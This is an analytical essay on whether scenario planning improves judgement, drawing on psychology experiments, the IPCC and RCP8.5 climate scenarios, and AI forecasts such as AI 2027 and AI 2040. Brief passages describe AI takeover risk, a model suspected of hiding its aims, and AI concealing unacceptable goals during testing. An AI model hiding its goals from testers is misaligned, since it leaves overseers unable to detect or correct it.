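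Phadnis and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that scenarios can influence expert judgement, but the result is also rather worrying. The organisers assigned the scenarios at random, so an expert's scenario carried no information about which future was coming. The experts were asked whether the agency should make the investment at all, not whether it would be useful in that one future. Two equally knowledgeable experts could therefore give the agency different advice because they had received different scenarios.

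The scenario may have shown an expert a real use for a railway that she had missed, but she would have learned only about the uses that mattered in her own scenario. An agency would want to know whether seeing the other scenarios after lunch corrected this imbalance, which cannot be determined from the study's four main results.

Another of those results is that experts were less likely to change their minds when they started with the highest level of confidence. At the state department, 36% of these judgements changed after one scenario, compared with 73% of the rest. At the port, the figures were 37% and 76%. The limits of the scale are enough to explain the gap, a possibility the researchers also mention. Someone who is already certain that the agency should build a road can't become more favourable to it, so about half of the possible changes are unavailable, and half of 73% is roughly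 36%. The gap could also mean that confident experts dismiss scenarios that contradict them.

### From beliefs to choices

A planner may care less about whether scenarios improve her probability estimates than whether they lead her to a better plan. At the third workshop, held at a federal transport agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports. For each type, they had four options, ranging from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside for that type (the most flexible).

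| Strategy | Before the workshop | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This is a sizeable shift for a single day, although half the choices were still for the least flexible option. The experts could see from the questionnaire how flexible each option was, so some may have guessed which kind of answer a scenario workshop would favour. Flexibility also has a drawback, since money held in reserve doesn't repair the country's roads, which American engineers had graded "poor".

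Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied a different weakness, framing bias, which leads people to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. A manager might approve a plan that "saves 600 of 1,000 jobs" but reject one that "cuts 400". The researchers randomly assigned graduate management students to a full scenario exercise, part of one, or neither. They found that using scenarios reduced framing bias and led students to rate their decisions more highly.

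The first finding deserves more weight than the second, because people who have put effort into an exercise have a reason to think it helped. Random assignment and a control group also make this experiment a stronger test than the transport workshops. It is weaker in its choice of participants and task, since Derbyshire and colleagues doubt that students working on an artificial problem can stand in for executives working on a real one.

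Gong and colleagues compared scenarios with forecasts in *Testing the scenario hypothesis* (2017). Participants used a computer tool to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, and the tool presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as a forecast. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did reasonably well across the whole range of conditions, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

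That extra attention to bad outcomes could be the same habit that inflates probabilities in the laboratory. Whether it does harm depends on the decision. Suppose the true chance of a chip embargo next year is 5%, and an embargo would cost a company $40 million unless it had a reserve supplier. The reserve is worth up to $2 million. A manager who has never thought about an embargo won't buy it at any price. After reading a scenario, she might put the chance at 15%, three times too high, and be willing to pay up to $6 million. If the reserve costs $1 million, the scenario will have led her to the right decision despite the inflated forecast. If it costs $4 million, she will pay twice what it is worth.

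Most of the experiments that find distortion don't contradict those that find a benefit, because the first kind measures how likely people think one event is, and the second measures ranges, consistency or choices. Schoemaker's results and those of Kuhn and Sniezek are harder to reconcile, and more experiments with control groups would help. For now, scenarios seem useful for getting people to consider a danger they have ignored, but poorly suited to estimating how likely it is.

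### Does scenario planning work?

By 1981, 38% of the 1,000 largest American companies said they used scenario planning. Research on the method still lags behind its use. Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature and found only three experiments, all using students, on whether it influences managers' judgement (Schoemaker; Kuhn and Sniezek; Meissner and Wulf).

Later reviews are no more encouraging. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, find that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely offers robust evidence. The European Environment Agency gathered 52 studies of how organisations use scenarios and called for more research with a broader evidence base. Abdelwahed and colleagues, who want to automate scenario planning, say the evidence that it counters biases is mixed.

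Shell's story lacks a comparison with companies that didn't use scenario planning. A field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) made that comparison and found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But successful companies can more easily afford planning departments, so the profits may have come before the planning.

A controlled experiment inside a company would be difficult because researchers would have to give scenarios to some executives and keep them from others who sit in the same meetings. Derbyshire and colleagues also cite a count of at least 23 ways of building scenarios, and a result for one may not hold for another.

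There is better evidence for the problem that scenario planning is meant to solve. Audia and colleagues (2000) gave two groups the same management task but told one that the company had done well in the past and the other that it had done badly. Past success made people slower to change strategy when conditions changed. Wack saw the same complacency arise from forecasts that were usually right, although it doesn't follow that scenarios cure it.

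None of these experiments used a scenario about AI, and AI 2027 differs from their materials in ways that could affect the results. It is far longer than a sentence about Poland, it comes with research notes, and many of its readers already had strong opinions. Researchers could test its effect directly and fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to read either AI 2027 or an equally long article about something else, then asking both groups how likely superintelligence is by the end of 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. They could also ask how likely it is to arrive after 2040 or never, to see whether that answer and the one for 2040 add up to 100%. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether any change had lasted.

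## How do the number of scenarios and their stated odds change what readers conclude?

Readers of several scenarios have to decide how much weight to give each one. If the authors give no odds, readers look for other clues, such as which scenario is in the middle or which best fits the latest news. Odds can help, but readers also need to know what the odds refer to, which is harder to specify for a story than it seems.

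### The middle one of three

Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team after Wack, warned planners in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) against ending up with three scenarios. He thought people new to the method would decide that one was the middle or most likely case and treat it as a forecast.

Readers given three scenarios may plausibly settle on the middle one, but there is little direct evidence that they do. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) describes a 1987 experiment in which Schnaars and Topol gave people past sales figures along with an optimistic, a pessimistic and a "middle ground" scenario. The scenarios made people more confident in their sales forecasts, but the forecasts were no more accurate. Settling on the middle scenario could explain the overconfidence, but so could other things.

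The British AI scenarios could have this problem even though there are five. The Government Office for Science groups them by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. A hurried reader could easily take "continues" for the official forecast, because it is in the middle and sounds like what will happen if nothing unusual does.

### Opposite scenarios don't cancel out

A designer could drop the middle scenario and offer one good future and one bad one. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal tested this on 68 business students, who saw 20 weeks of past sales for six phones and tablets and forecast the next week's demand. Two of the three groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other. One phone's optimistic scenario mentioned good reviews and the state of the economy, while its pessimistic scenario described a dispute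 with the supplier of a key part.

The researchers created the sales figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so 125 was the best forecast for every product.

| Who made the forecast | Average error, in units |
|---|---|
| Students without scenarios | 16.9 |
| Students with a mild pair | 24.3 |
| Students with a strong pair | 23.4 |
| Forecasting software | 10.7 |

Reading the scenarios made the students' forecast errors about 40% larger. The students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest week's sales and discounted the other. For the steadier products, students raised their forecasts by about 11 units for every 10 units that the latest week's sales were above average if they had no scenarios, and by about 15 if they had them. After a high week, students with scenarios therefore forecast even higher sales, as if a random rise were the start of a trend.

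The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. Students in all three groups thought demand was much steadier than it was. Those who had read scenarios still rated their usefulness for forecasting above 4 out of 5.

The experiment was a hard test for scenarios because its stories contained no information about demand, whereas a real dispute with a supplier would be a good reason to lower a forecast. Since no group read one scenario or three, the results can't show that two is worse than any other number. But they make it doubtful that readers will balance two opposing stories just because the author has. Someone who reads a slow and a fast AI scenario the week an impressive new model comes out may find the fast one more convincing than they would have a month earlier.

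Readers can also draw different conclusions from a scenario when they have seen its opposite. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, asked people to forecast product demand and a stock index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. People gave more extreme forecasts if they had also seen the opposite scenario, even though it shouldn't have affected their answers. Similarly, a scenario with fast AI progress could seem faster when it appears next to one in which progress stalls.

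### Whose future is it?

People may also ignore a pessimistic scenario altogether if it is about their own plans. In the second of five experiments in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000), students described how they would finish a school assignment. The researchers then told them to imagine that this hadn't happened and to write a different scenario, and later a third. The students gave a completion date for each scenario and finally predicted when they would really finish.

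| | Average days before the deadline |
|---|---|
| First scenario | 1.84 |
| Second scenario | 1.59 |
| Third scenario | 0.94 |
| Final prediction | 1.79 |
| When they finished | 0.98 |

The students' third scenario was, on average, almost exactly right, but their final prediction stayed close to their first scenario. In another experiment, participants wrote a best case and a worst case. The order made no significant difference to their predictions, and a group that wrote no scenarios made similar predictions.

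In the last two experiments, students wrote either an optimistic or a pessimistic scenario about finishing their own tax returns, and predicted when they would finish. Those who had to make a pessimistic scenario plausible did not predict finishing later than those who had to make it implausible. Other students then each read one of these scenarios and estimated when its writer had finished. Readers of optimistic scenarios estimated about 22 days before the deadline, and readers of pessimistic ones about 6.

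These readers knew the researchers had told each writer which kind of scenario to produce, so a scenario's tone was not evidence about its writer. The tone still moved their predictions by 15 days, too far in both directions. The writers the researchers could reach had finished an average of 12 days before the deadline.

Newby-Clark and colleagues think people disregard gloomy scenarios about their own tasks because they want to finish early and believe they can overcome obstacles. They accept that the people who wrote the scenarios also knew more about their own affairs than the people who read them, which could explain part of the difference. Whatever the reason, the same official might be too easily swayed by a story about what AI companies will do and ignore one in which her own department's preparations finish two years late.

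The same paper suggests that Schoemaker's results may differ from those of Kuhn and Sniezek because of who wrote the scenarios. In the earlier research it reviews, people became less confident when they wrote their own scenarios and more confident when researchers supplied them. Most people who read about the future of AI are reading scenarios that someone else wrote.

### Climate scenarios without probabilities

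Climate researchers have argued about odds for much longer than AI forecasters have. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It grouped them into four families, partly so that none would be in the middle. It gave no probabilities and presented all the scenarios as equally sound.

The following year, the IPCC used these scenarios to project warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C by 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers needed to know how likely the top of that range was. He argued that if the experts didn't give probabilities, users who knew less would supply their own. He also showed that the apparent chance of dangerous warming depended heavily on which scenarios and climate models one combined.

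Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, defended the omission in the same journal. They argued that scientists can often get the probability of a natural event from repeated measurements, but future emissions depend on choices that people haven't made yet. Population, income and technology also affect one another, so nobody can simply multiply their separate odds. They feared that subjective probabilities would make the uncertainty look smaller than it was.

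Their point about choices is a serious objection to a single, unconditional number, since a forecast of high emissions might lead governments to cut them. But experts can give odds that assume no additional climate policy, as the IPCC's scenarios already did. The worry about poor-quality numbers is harder to answer, but refusing to publish odds didn't stop others from doing so. That summer, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a 90% range of 1.7°C to 4.9°C in *Science*, calculated by treating the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely.

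When every scenario gets equal odds, the forecast depends on how many scenarios of each kind the authors happened to write. If the IPCC had added ten more high-emissions scenarios, the same method would have produced a warmer forecast without any new evidence.

Granger Morgan and David Keith, in *Improving the way we think about projecting future emissions of greenhouse gases* (2008), criticised the storylines themselves, arguing that a few detailed stories make people overconfident because the details make those futures easy to imagine and people then overlook others. They preferred simpler methods that give probabilities for ranges of emissions and look for many different routes to the same outcome. Their psychological argument rests on laboratory work like Tversky and Kahneman's, not on a test of people who had used the IPCC's scenarios.

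### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

By 2011, climate researchers had replaced the old set with four pathways. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre that it reaches by 2100. Its emissions were at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. That percentile doesn't measure how likely RCP8.5 was, because researchers don't write scenarios in proportion to their likelihood.

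Many researchers and reports nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", partly because it was the only one of the four pathways that assumed no climate policy, so it looked like what would happen if governments did nothing. Scientists also had a good reason to use it often, since strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a climate model. A reader who saw it in study after study could reasonably have concluded that experts expected it.

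Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that emissions that high would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and that policies at the time pointed to about 3°C of warming, not 5°C. They wanted researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one, and to say how plausible their scenarios were.

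Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of RCP8.5, and that RCP8.5 remained the best match up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters answered that this match relied heavily on emissions from land use, which are very uncertain. The four pathways had also barely separated by 2020, so a good fit until then is weak evidence about 2100. A better defence of RCP8.5 is that warming could release more carbon from soils and permafrost than expected, which could raise carbon dioxide in the air to nearly the same level even if people emitted less.

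The critics have largely won the argument about emissions. In 2021, the IPCC described the likelihood of scenarios such as RCP8.5 as low, given developments in energy. The plan for CMIP7, the next international round of climate modelling, treats emissions that high as implausible because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends. RCP8.5 can still be useful for studying how the climate responds to extreme warming.

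A stated probability might not have stopped people from calling RCP8.5 "business as usual". Its creators had described it as a high-emissions scenario from the start, and many users missed or ignored this, much as newspapers missed the difference between a mode and a median in AI 2027. But a probability would at least have given reviewers something to check the phrase against.

### Silence and odds in AI scenarios

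In the 2026 edition of its scenarios, the Government Office for Science puts the likelihood of each one "outside the scope of this report" and argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. That is true, but probabilities can still help an official see how uncertain the experts are.

Without stated odds, a reader can easily invent her own. If she treats the five scenarios as equally likely, she gives AI progress a 40% chance of slowing, a 40% chance of continuing and a 20% chance of taking off, because only one of the five describes a take-off. If she treats the three trajectories as equally likely, she gives take-off a 33% chance. The scenarios give her no basis for choosing between these estimates, or for knowing whether both are badly wrong.

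The office does address likelihood in its key findings. It says that AI will probably become more autonomous by 2030 and that it expects a few companies to keep their dominance. It could make these forecasts with or without the five scenarios.

The AI Futures Project gives odds for *AI 2040* in a supplement by Lifland, which compares ways the United States might respond to the prospect of superintelligence. The project's announcement only calls the recommended plan "plausible enough to aim for". *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), an article for a Japanese consultancy, reports the odds as follows. The odds that each plan happens are the range across five of the *AI 2040* authors. The last column is Lifland's median and assumes that the plan is attempted from early 2029.

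| Plan | What happens | Odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover if tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | Sabotage of China's AI, with the extra time spent on safety | 8–15% | 50% (sabotage by force) |
| C+ | Slowdown through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C | Slowdown by the leading company alone | 10–20% | 40% |
| D | Race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

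"Other" includes Plan S, an indefinite halt. All five authors think Plan D is the most likely. Larsen gives it 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean each give it 30%, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%.

Readers can misunderstand figures like these. The first version of Hamamoto's article gave 42% as the team's estimated chance of success. When he reread the supplement, he found that 42% was Lifland's median chance of a "great future" if Plan A is tried. Even the most optimistic author gives Plan A only a 15% chance of happening. Multiplying that by Lifland's 42% gives about a 6% chance that Plan A happens and leads to a great future.

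The odds also depend on how broadly each plan is defined. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%, slightly higher than the figures in the supplement. The looser wording may explain the difference, because more futures count as "something like" a plan than meet its definition. The authors may also have changed their minds. According to the description of a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

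The supplement handles this fairly well by defining the plans as categories. A company-led slowdown has to last at least a month to count as Plan C, and a race in which less than 1% of resources goes to safety counts as an even worse "Plan E". The 25–50% for Plan D is therefore the probability of any race that meets the definition, not just the published story in which AI automates coding in early 2030 and superintelligence arrives in early 2031. A race that started two years earlier would still count as Plan D.

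### "Most like scenario B"

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. In the rapid one, it can outperform any human software engineer, write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks.

The institute asks what share of the panel will say, at the end of 2030, that the world is closest to each scenario, rather than how likely each scenario is to come true. In its first results, published in 2025, the average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid, which leaves about half for moderate.

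A big advantage of this wording is that the shares must add up to 100%, because every possible world is closest to one of the three stories. But the chances that the stories come true exactly as written might add up to almost nothing.

But which scenario is "closest" depends on which others are available. In an invented example, a forecaster is unsure what share of remote jobs AI will be able to do in 2030. She considers scenarios of 10%, 40% and 90%, and then someone adds a fourth at 60%.

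| Scenario | Share of remote jobs AI can do | Chance of being closest, with three scenarios | Chance of being closest, with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Moderate | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Fast | 60% | – | 23% |
| Extreme | 90% | 25% | 17% |

The respondent's beliefs about AI haven't changed, but her figure for the extreme scenario has dropped from 25% to 17%. It dropped because the extreme scenario was the closest match for any outcome above 65% when the survey offered three scenarios, but only for outcomes above 75% when it offered four. A newspaper that compared the two surveys could report that experts had become less worried about extreme AI.

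The chance that the scenario "happens" differs from both figures and depends on what counts as happening. If it only requires that AI can do between 35% and 45% of remote jobs, she might give it 12%. If the scenario's story about wages, elections and treaties must also be right, she might give it less than 1%. All of these answers are consistent, but a reader who hears only "moderate: 45%" can't tell which question the number answers.

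Real scenarios are harder to compare because they differ in many ways. If AI outdoes every software engineer in 2030 but still writes terrible novels, panel members could reasonably disagree about which scenario is closest. The institute's question also makes it hard to separate uncertainty from disagreement. An expert could answer 23% for the rapid scenario because she expects 23% of the panel to choose it, or because she thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will. A planner would probably treat those two forecasts very differently.

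A set of scenarios can avoid most of these problems by attaching odds to fixed ranges and using each story as an example of what could happen within one. The forecaster above could give a 30% chance that AI can do less than 25% of remote jobs, a 45% chance of 25–65% and a 25% chance of more. Adding another story wouldn't change those numbers. The British trajectories are already close to this, since they mainly describe how AI compares with humans at cognitive tasks. The office would only need to close the gaps between them and ask its experts for odds that assume the UK government takes no action.

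Organisers still have a reasonable case for withholding the odds during a workshop. An official who hears that the Take-Off scenario has a 5% chance may not bother to test her policy against it, even if it would do enormous damage. The organisers could let her find the policy's weaknesses first, then show her the odds when she decides how much to spend on fixing them.

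## What changes when the same scenario is moved to a later date?

A reader who thinks a scenario's date is too early can move it later in several ways. A shift delays every event by the same amount. A stretch makes everything take proportionally longer. A rewrite keeps the final milestone but changes the events leading to it. People call all of these "longer timelines", and all of them can reach the final milestone in the same month.

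| Milestone | AI 2027 | Shifted by 32 months | Stretched to half speed | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes research on algorithms 50% faster | January 2026 | September 2028 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | November 2029 | February 2029 | June 2029, in China |
| Leaders decide whether to keep using a suspect model | October 2027 | June 2030 | April 2030 | May 2030, in Beijing |
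| Superintelligence | December 2027 | August 2030 | August 2030 | August 2030 |

(The stretch doubles every interval, counting in whole months from April 2025, when AI 2027 came out. The rewrite is invented. In it, an investment crash in 2028 ruins the leading American company, and a Chinese company using Chinese chips gets there first.)

Someone who hears only that the forecast for superintelligence has moved from 2027 to 2030 can't tell whether the forecaster has shifted, stretched or rewritten the story. In the shifted story, a government still has only nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. In the stretched story it has 18 months, which might be long enough to pass a law. In the rewritten story, an American official who prepared to supervise an American company would have prepared for the wrong situation.

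Early milestones can show which version is more accurate. The shift delays the first milestone by 32 months, while the stretch delays it by only nine. METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that AI had probably made research at least 50% faster by October 2026, so a shift of nearly three years looked wrong by then.

### Grading AI 2027 against events

The AI Futures Project has mostly treated the delay to its AI 2027 scenario as the same events happening more slowly. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened and estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

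The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, a level the story's companies had reached in June. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The leading American company was three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals in the story, while the authors estimated the real lead at no more than two months.

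Revenue, computing power and model capabilities need not all run late by the same percentage. Revenue depends on how many customers find AI worth paying for, while computing power depends on how quickly companies can buy chips and build data centres. A company's revenue can therefore stay on schedule even if its models are late.

The result also depends on what the authors compare events with. METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI could handle rose 1.04 times as fast as in a typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 in the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty curve the authors had published.

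Averaging the results also takes judgement. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the 58–66% figure comes from averaging within categories first. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The story's later dates depend most on how much AI speeds up AI research, and this speedup was well behind the scenario, mainly because AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. In a comment on the grading, AI Futures Project explains that the scenario came out before a METR experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The project's estimate of the speedup for late 2025 was about what AI 2027 had assumed for the start of the story.

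This gap looks more like a fixed delay of about eight months than a slower pace. If AI's help to researchers then grew as fast as in the story, it would stay about eight months behind instead of falling further behind. Treating the gap as a slower pace would then overstate the eventual delay. The authors concede that "pace" is a less natural description for this measure.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate from 65% to 70–90%. The rise may not mean that progress had sped up, because the group had since removed its predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power from the list. Its biggest error was now about public attention to AI, which had hardly changed in the survey it was using. The group wonders whether it chose the wrong survey. Public attention seems an odd thing to include in any case, since a lack of it doesn't slow AI progress.

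### From a pace to a date

The authors turn a pace into a date by stretching the time since publication:

new date = April 2025 + (date in the story − April 2025) ÷ pace

The calculation puts the story's full automation of coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after April 2025. At 75% of the story's pace, reaching it takes 1.75 ÷ 0.75, or about 2.3 years, which moves the date to mid-2027. The table applies the same formula to other paces and to superintelligence, which the story puts at the end of 2027.

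| Pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | Start of August 2027 | Start of December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

Counting from March 2027, when the superhuman coder appears in the story, instead of January would move the 75% date to about November 2027. Using January is partly justified, because the milestone the authors were forecasting in August was slightly easier to reach than a superhuman coder.

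Slowing down a scenario also changes where its events fall relative to fixed dates such as elections. Americans elect a president in November 2028, and the winner takes office in January 2029. AI 2027 has superintelligence arriving almost a year before that election. At 75% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence arrives between the election and the inauguration, and at 65% it arrives under the new president. The technical half of the story might still work, but the scenes in which the government decides what to do would need rewriting.

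The formula also assumes a constant pace, but in February its authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Their 65% window for the whole run from automated coding to superintelligence had been late 2027–mid-2029, and allowing for the slowdown moved it to mid-2028–mid-2030.

By August, Kokotajlo was giving the formula little weight. It brought his forecast for automated coding forward by one month. He relied mainly on a model that extrapolates from the length of coding tasks AI can do, from AI companies' revenue, or from how much AI speeds up programmers. For the last method, his middle estimate was that AI doubled programmers' speed, and that this 100% increase was itself doubling every five months. He thought coding would be fully automated when AI made it 20 times as fast, a 1,900% increase. In a simplified calculation, getting there takes a little over four doublings,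 or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028.

This method has the same weakness as the grading, because nobody knows the starting point well. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the current speed-up was only 4%. Using that figure and changing nothing else gives spring 2030.

Then METR's November report on Anthropic persuaded the authors that AI's help to researchers was now ahead of the scenario. An official who had divided every date by 0.65 in February would have had to redo them nine months later. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping.

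### A different world in 2035

Much longer delays are a bigger problem because AI would arrive in a world the original scenario doesn't describe. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares arrival in 2028 with 2035. He expects 2028 to have the same president and much the same companies and technology as today, and for that date he would bet on something like AI 2027, with a company recklessly letting AI improve itself.

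By 2035, the United States will be in the presidential term after next. An investment bubble may have burst and destroyed today's leading AI companies. American export controls may have backfired by giving China 13 years and a strong reason to build its own chip industry. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan may have cut off the West's main supply of chips. Unemployment could be above 10%, which would make possible regulations that no politician would propose now. AI itself may work differently, since large language models didn't exist nine years ago. Ord also worries that people who warn about AI will have lost influence after years without the predicted upheaval.

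He concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should be more open to ideas that wouldn't work today, be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now runs the companies and governments, and spend less time on the daily AI news.

Some things stay the same over nine years. Donald Trump was president of the United States and Xi Jinping led China in both 2017 and 2026. But Anthropic didn't exist in 2017, and most people didn't know what a language model was. A plan made in 2017 that depended on the leading AI companies or their methods would have aged much worse than one that depended on rivalry between the US and Chinese governments.

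Some features of AI 2027 would probably survive a delay to 2035. A company whose AI can do research will still want to use it on AI research to get ahead of competitors. Its managers will still have to decide what to do if they suspect the AI is hiding its aims, unless researchers have found a reliable way to check. Spies will still want to steal the best model, though the US may be stealing it from China instead of the reverse.

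Other features look much more likely to change. The story's committee votes to continue partly because a Chinese company is two months behind, but by 2035 that company could easily be two years behind or two years ahead. In the story, a leaked memo also reveals the danger to the public in October 2027. If the leak came after a decade of AI taking people's jobs, the public would already have held strong opinions about AI for years.

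The last stage could also go faster in a later story than in the original. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that the speed of AI progress depends heavily on the total amount of computing power, which keeps growing. If only a single idea is missing in 2035, the company that finds it may have far more chips to run it on than OpenBrain had in 2027. A good late scenario might therefore need a slower beginning and a faster end, which neither shifting nor stretching the original timeline would produce.

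Ord's argument implies that a scenario moved to a later date with nothing else changed would be a poor picture of 2035, but planners can still use one to isolate the effect of the date. Shell's planners did this with their "phantom" scenarios. Changing everything else at the same time would have made it harder for them to see the drawbacks of preparing too soon.

### Fixing the year or the milestone

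The British Government Office for Science sets its scenarios in 2030 and varies how capable AI has become by then, so their dates don't move. The AI Futures Project instead picks a milestone, such as automated coding, and varies the year in which AI reaches it.

A single forecast can answer both kinds of question. If AI doesn't lose abilities once it has them, the chance that it reaches a milestone by the end of 2030 equals the chance that it is at least that capable at the end of 2030. The forecaster who shared out a hundred beads put 42 of them in 2030 or earlier. She could tell one official that transformative AI has a 42% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and another that it exists at that date in 42 out of 100 possible futures.

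The officials would still ask different questions. An official who runs unemployment benefits and uses the British scenarios will ask whether the system would cope in 2030 if firms had replaced much of their staff, or if they had barely started. That suits a department with a five-year budget. One who uses the AI Futures forecasts will ask what has to be ready before AI can replace programmers, and how soon that could happen. That suits someone writing safety rules, which are useless if they take effect after the systems they are meant to control have arrived.

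Each approach can also mislead. A 2030 scenario with slow progress doesn't cover what happens if progress speeds up sharply in January 2031, so an official may wrongly conclude that she can stop preparing. Ord's complaint is that fixing the milestone encourages people to argue about the year and forget that everything around the milestone changes too. An official could ask the fixed-year team for a second set of scenarios for 2035, and ask the milestone team to describe who would be in government and which companies would be ahead if the milestone came at an early, middle or late date.

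### Moving the date on purpose

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. AI Futures Project recommends this course but doesn't expect governments to take it.

In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo describes how the delay would work. The two governments agree to prevent a runaway process of AI improving AI. Each regulates its own companies and can check what the other country's companies are doing. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in data centres too large to hide, and he estimates that the checking equipment would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Companies have to publish their research, which lets others catch up and prevents anyone from gaining a commanding lead.

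AI continues to improve until the mid-2030s, when it matches the best human experts at practically everything, and then the governments pause further improvement. Huge numbers of these expert-level AIs help work out how to make a superintelligence safe. If they haven't managed it by 2040, the pause can continue.

The pause creates a new danger because companies keep building data centres while it lasts. If the agreement collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power and end much sooner. The plan therefore calls for destroying data centres built since the deal if the deal fails. Without this requirement, a treaty would delay the dangerous part of the scenario but also make it unfold faster. The requirement seems the least believable part of the mechanism, because it is hard to imagine a government destroying its newest data centres just as its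 rival starts racing again.

Readers also questioned whether Plan A slows down the right thing. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement feared that somebody would publish an algorithm so efficient that it needed no giant data centre, and wanted limits on sharing research. Others pointed out that the plan does try to slow the discovery of better algorithms. The project replied that restricting publication would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another commenter preferred to limit computing power much more strictly and let algorithms improve, and thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

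Kokotajlo wants about a decade because some failures would be invisible until it was too late to fix them. An AI clever enough to know its goals are unacceptable could hide them during testing. He expects that researchers will have to stop and start again several times, and he thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for humans working alone.

The scenario moves the 2030 story ten years later and also changes what happens in it. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and a dividend paid to every citizen replaces their wages. The governments let the economy double in size every year. Kokotajlo expects that political parties and ideologies would be unrecognisable by 2037. People have lived with expert-level AI for several years by the time superintelligence arrives, so the scenario takes Ord's point further than he does.

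### Selective optimism

Plan A's political assumptions are much more generous. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the scenario's America "makes only good choices" while other countries behave as they naturally would. The essay defends this as a way to set a minimum standard. If a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, voters can ask whether that would turn out better than Plan A.

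A consultant paid to criticise the project's drafts published some remaining objections at the launch. The main one was that an optimistic forecast mixes up what the authors want with what they think they can get. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and humanity hands over control in 2040. The consultant thought this far too quick for most people to understand and consent to. The authors might agree and have chosen this pace only because they thought nothing slower was politically possible, but a reader can't tell. The consultant had advised them to remove every date after the deal, and feared that most people would take the title to mean that humanity should hand power to AI by 2040.

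The critique also objected that the scenario treats a race with China as the natural course of events, when both governments might be more afraid of what AI would do to politics at home. It also found the scenario too uncritical of the idea of a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

Kokotajlo replied that he had some sympathy with the criticisms but firmly rejected the last one, citing his record of published predictions and the team's efforts to model the leap. His answer shows that the team had thought hard about fast progress, but it doesn't show that they were right. On China, he seems to have moved somewhat towards the critic's position. By the end of July he was telling Rodriguez that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

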